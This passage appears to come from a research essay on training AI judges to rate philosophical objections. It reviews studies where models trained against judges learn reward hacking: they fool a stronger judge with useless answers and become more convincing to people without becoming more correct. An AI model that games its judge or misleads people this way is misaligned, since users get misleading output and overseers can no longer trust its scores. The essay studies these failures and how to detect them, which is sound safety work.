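where μ is the expert's rating on the digit scale, σ sets the width of the spread, and the sum runs over the digits j from 0 to 9. If p(k) is the probability that the model gives to digit k, training lowers the cross-entropy,

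loss = −Σ q(k) log p(k)

which is smallest when the model's probabilities match the target. Suppose the expert's rating is 4.5 and σ is 1. The target then gives 35 percent each to 4 and 5, 13 percent each to 3 and 6, about 2 percent each to 2 and 7, and almost nothing to the rest.

The average alone would be a simpler target, but a model could reach an average of 4.5 by giving half its probability to 0 and half to 9. Those probabilities would imply that the objection was either worthless or perfect, when the expert thought it was middling. Including the spread in the target prevents this, and also allows for uncertainty in the expert's rating, because a near miss is penalized much less than a large error.

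The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in five different ways. After three passes through the training data, called epochs, the model ranked unseen objections better in all five splits. It closed about half the gap between the original Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8. On one split they also trained a model for twelve epochs, which further lowered its ranking error, the average penalty for putting two objections in the wrong order:

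| Ranking error on one split | English | Mandarin translation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| After 3 epochs | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| After 12 epochs | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

The longer run halved the error using only 262 objections. That is too few to teach a model philosophy, so the training probably brought out an ability the model already had and taught it how the experts use their scale. This is encouraging because a few hundred careful ratings are feasible to collect. However, the twelve-epoch result comes from a single split and needs to be repeated on the others.

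The model improved mostly at recognizing bad objections. On one split, the expert rated some objections 0.1 or lower out of 1. Before training, the model gave at least 0.9 to 29 percent of those written by models and 10 percent of those written by humans. After three epochs, it gave none of them such a high score.

A judge that filters out bad objections is useful to someone who wants to read only the best of twenty. As a reward for training another model, it could stop providing useful guidance once that model no longer writes bad objections. The judge would then have to distinguish good objections from excellent ones, and there is less evidence that its own training helped with that.

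### Learning to please the judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + random noise

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term. Overrating every objection by 0.2 does no harm, because the group average also rises by 0.2 and the advantages in DeepSeek's formula stay the same. But if the judge adds 0.3 for fluent prose, a fluent objection worth 0.5 scores 0.8 and beats a clumsy one worth 0.7. Training then pushes the model toward fluency at the expense of substance.

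In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model received credit it didn't deserve on medical and scientific questions. Every 25 training steps, they asked three leading AI models whether the model being trained had met the criteria for which it had newly received credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

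With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not trend upward. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, most often accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that gave a claim without the required reason. A judge of arguments could easily make the same mistake by accepting an objection that mentions a doubtful premise but not what is wrong with it.

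Even a judge that applied the rubric correctly could reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

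The likely reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including particular content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. LMCA's rubric is less exposed to this problem because its raters score correctness and "dead weight", but it will have other gaps.

A more accurate judge is not necessarily safer to train against. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated GPT-OSS-120B's ratings as the ground truth, trained smaller judges to imitate them, and then trained other models against those judges. When the judges gave a score immediately, the models trained against them ended up with nearly perfect scores from their own judge but falling scores from GPT-OSS-120B. Using larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it.

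Models trained against judges that reasoned before scoring learned to deceive GPT-OSS-120B. Because the models did well with it too, the reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem until the researchers read the answers. The answers were useless to the person asking, yet they also earned high marks from GPT-4.1 on a popular benchmark. Warning the judge about the trick in its instructions did not help.

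Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal that models could learn to exploit the judges without reasoning. One of these judges had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 for agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, slightly higher than the 0.86 of a smaller reasoning judge. Giving it rubrics raised its alpha to 0.90, but the models still learned to exploit it.

The conceptual reasoning judge scores without reasoning, and all the evidence for it comes from accuracy tests of this kind. Its developers have not yet trained a model against it, and they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge in such training. Liu and colleagues' results suggest the developers are right, though those experiments ran for up to 1,200 steps and a shorter run might do less damage. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with the weak judge, HealthBench scores rose until step 200 and then began to fall.

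### Errors that nobody notices

Anyone can recognize a useless answer, so Forethought worries more about errors that people cannot see, a danger it calls epistemic misalignment. The cause is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being reliable once people optimize for it. A tool can therefore mislead people without having hidden aims.

On this account, a lack of ground truth only keeps tools from getting very good while training methods are weak. It becomes dangerous when the methods are strong enough to improve a tool greatly but train it toward slightly the wrong target. Forethought gives the example of digital minds. People who trust a misleading tool might hand the future over to machines that feel nothing, or mistreat machines that have feelings.

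An LMCA example shows how a judge's opinions could affect its ratings. The position is that choosing a deaf child through IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. One objection is that the choice isn't worse for the deaf child, who would otherwise not have existed. This relies on a person-affecting view, on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody. Cooper and colleagues were unsure whether to rate the objection by its appeal, since many people find such views compelling, or to mark it down for the views' known problems. They aimed for a rating in between but did not always agree on what it should be.

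A judge that learned to give such objections low scores would do so wherever a person-affecting view came up. A model trained against it would then offer fewer of them, and its users would not know what they had missed. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* argues more generally that an AI judge of philosophy pulls the trained model toward the positions the judge already favors. Rating arguments instead of conclusions weakens this pull but does not remove it, because people's intuitions about an argument often depend on what they think of its conclusion.

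Errors may also pass from one judge to the next. Suppose a judge's ratings correlate at 0.9 with the experts', and each later judge is trained on the previous judge's ratings and correlates with them at 0.9. If the errors are random and independent, the fifth judge's ratings correlate with the experts' at 0.9^5, or about 0.59. New expert ratings would reveal this decline. A shared bias is harder to find, because each judge's ratings could match the previous judge's perfectly while all of them rated person-affecting objections too low. Forethought asks how developers could ensure that such errors shrink with each generation, and says it has no clear solution. It also expects human judgment to become a relatively more expensive part of development as AI takes over the rest.

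### More convincing but no more correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on human approval can lead it to mislead people. In one task, a model answered a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After the model was trained against a reward model made for the task, people approved its answers 6 percentage points more often, though the answers were hardly more often correct. When the model was wrong, people accepted its answer 65.1 percent of the time, up from 41.0 percent. In a programming task, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

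A flaw in the training setup weakens these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the story. The model in training received only the beginning, which in about 86 to 88 percent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question, so neither model could do much except produce or reward arguments that sounded good.

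Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They repeated only one of the three original setups, with a general reward model, and did not recruit people to judge the answers. The original study's first author defended withholding the story from the reward model, arguing that human judges in earlier work had not seen the full text either. But those judges had other help, such as quotations from the story. The published paper also does not mention that the reward model could not see the story.

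The correction matters a great deal for ordinary training because it suggests that a model learns to be right when the judge can check its answers. It is less reassuring about contested questions, where developers have no missing text to supply. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories short again, Llama 3.1's accuracy stayed close to chance, whereas the original model's had fallen. Llama 3.1 learned almost nothing about which answer was right from the approval of a judge that lacked the facts.

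Nobody can run the same experiment on a moral question, because it requires counting the wrong answers people accepted. The nearest substitute would be to plant flaws in moral arguments and test whether training a model against a judge makes people more likely to miss them.

### Checking the judge

Developers can look for reward hacking during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from a different model family grades the answers every 20 steps alongside the training judge. If the training judge's scores rise further and further above the stronger judge's, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. A constant gap is not a warning sign. However, the models in Liu and colleagues' experiments fooled the second judge as well, so people need to do some of the checking.

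That is practical if they check only a sample. Cooper and colleagues report that a short objection takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate. At 10 minutes each, rating 100 arguments at each of ten points in a training run would take 167 hours. Rating all 512,000 answers in the run described above would take more than 85,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work.

The experts should not be the people whose ratings trained the judge. So far, the conceptual reasoning judge has been tested on new objections, but only against ratings from LMCA, most of which came from one person. A test against other experts would show whether the judge has learned a standard that careful readers share or one reader's habits. LMCA already contains several hundred ratings by other people, so this test would take very little extra work.

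Paraphrase tests check whether the judge responds to style. When the researchers reworded the objections, the trained judge's ratings hardly changed and it kept its advantage over the untrained model. The Mandarin results were mixed after three epochs, with two of the five splits getting worse, but on the split with longer training the judge did almost as well in Mandarin as in English. The judge therefore can't be relying only on memorized English phrasing, though it could still be relying on a feature that survives translation. For instance, a judge that overrates thought experiments will do so in any language, and a model trained against it can learn to use more of them.

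The last remedy is to train on questions whose answers arrive later. A developer could reward an argument for how much it improves a reader's forecast. Suppose a reader thinks an event is 60 percent likely and an argument raises this to 80 percent. If the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.04, and the argument earns 0.12. If it does not happen, the error rises from 0.36 to 0.64, and the argument loses 0.28. With a true probability p, the expected reward is

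0.12p − 0.28(1 − p) = 0.4p − 0.28

which is positive only when p is above 0.7. Persuading the reader pays only if it brings them closer to the truth on average, so a model that merely became more convincing would lose reward.

This method could train a judge on arguments about next year's preschool enrollment, and perhaps about whether a new program will raise test scores, but no event will show whether a government has a duty to pay for the program.
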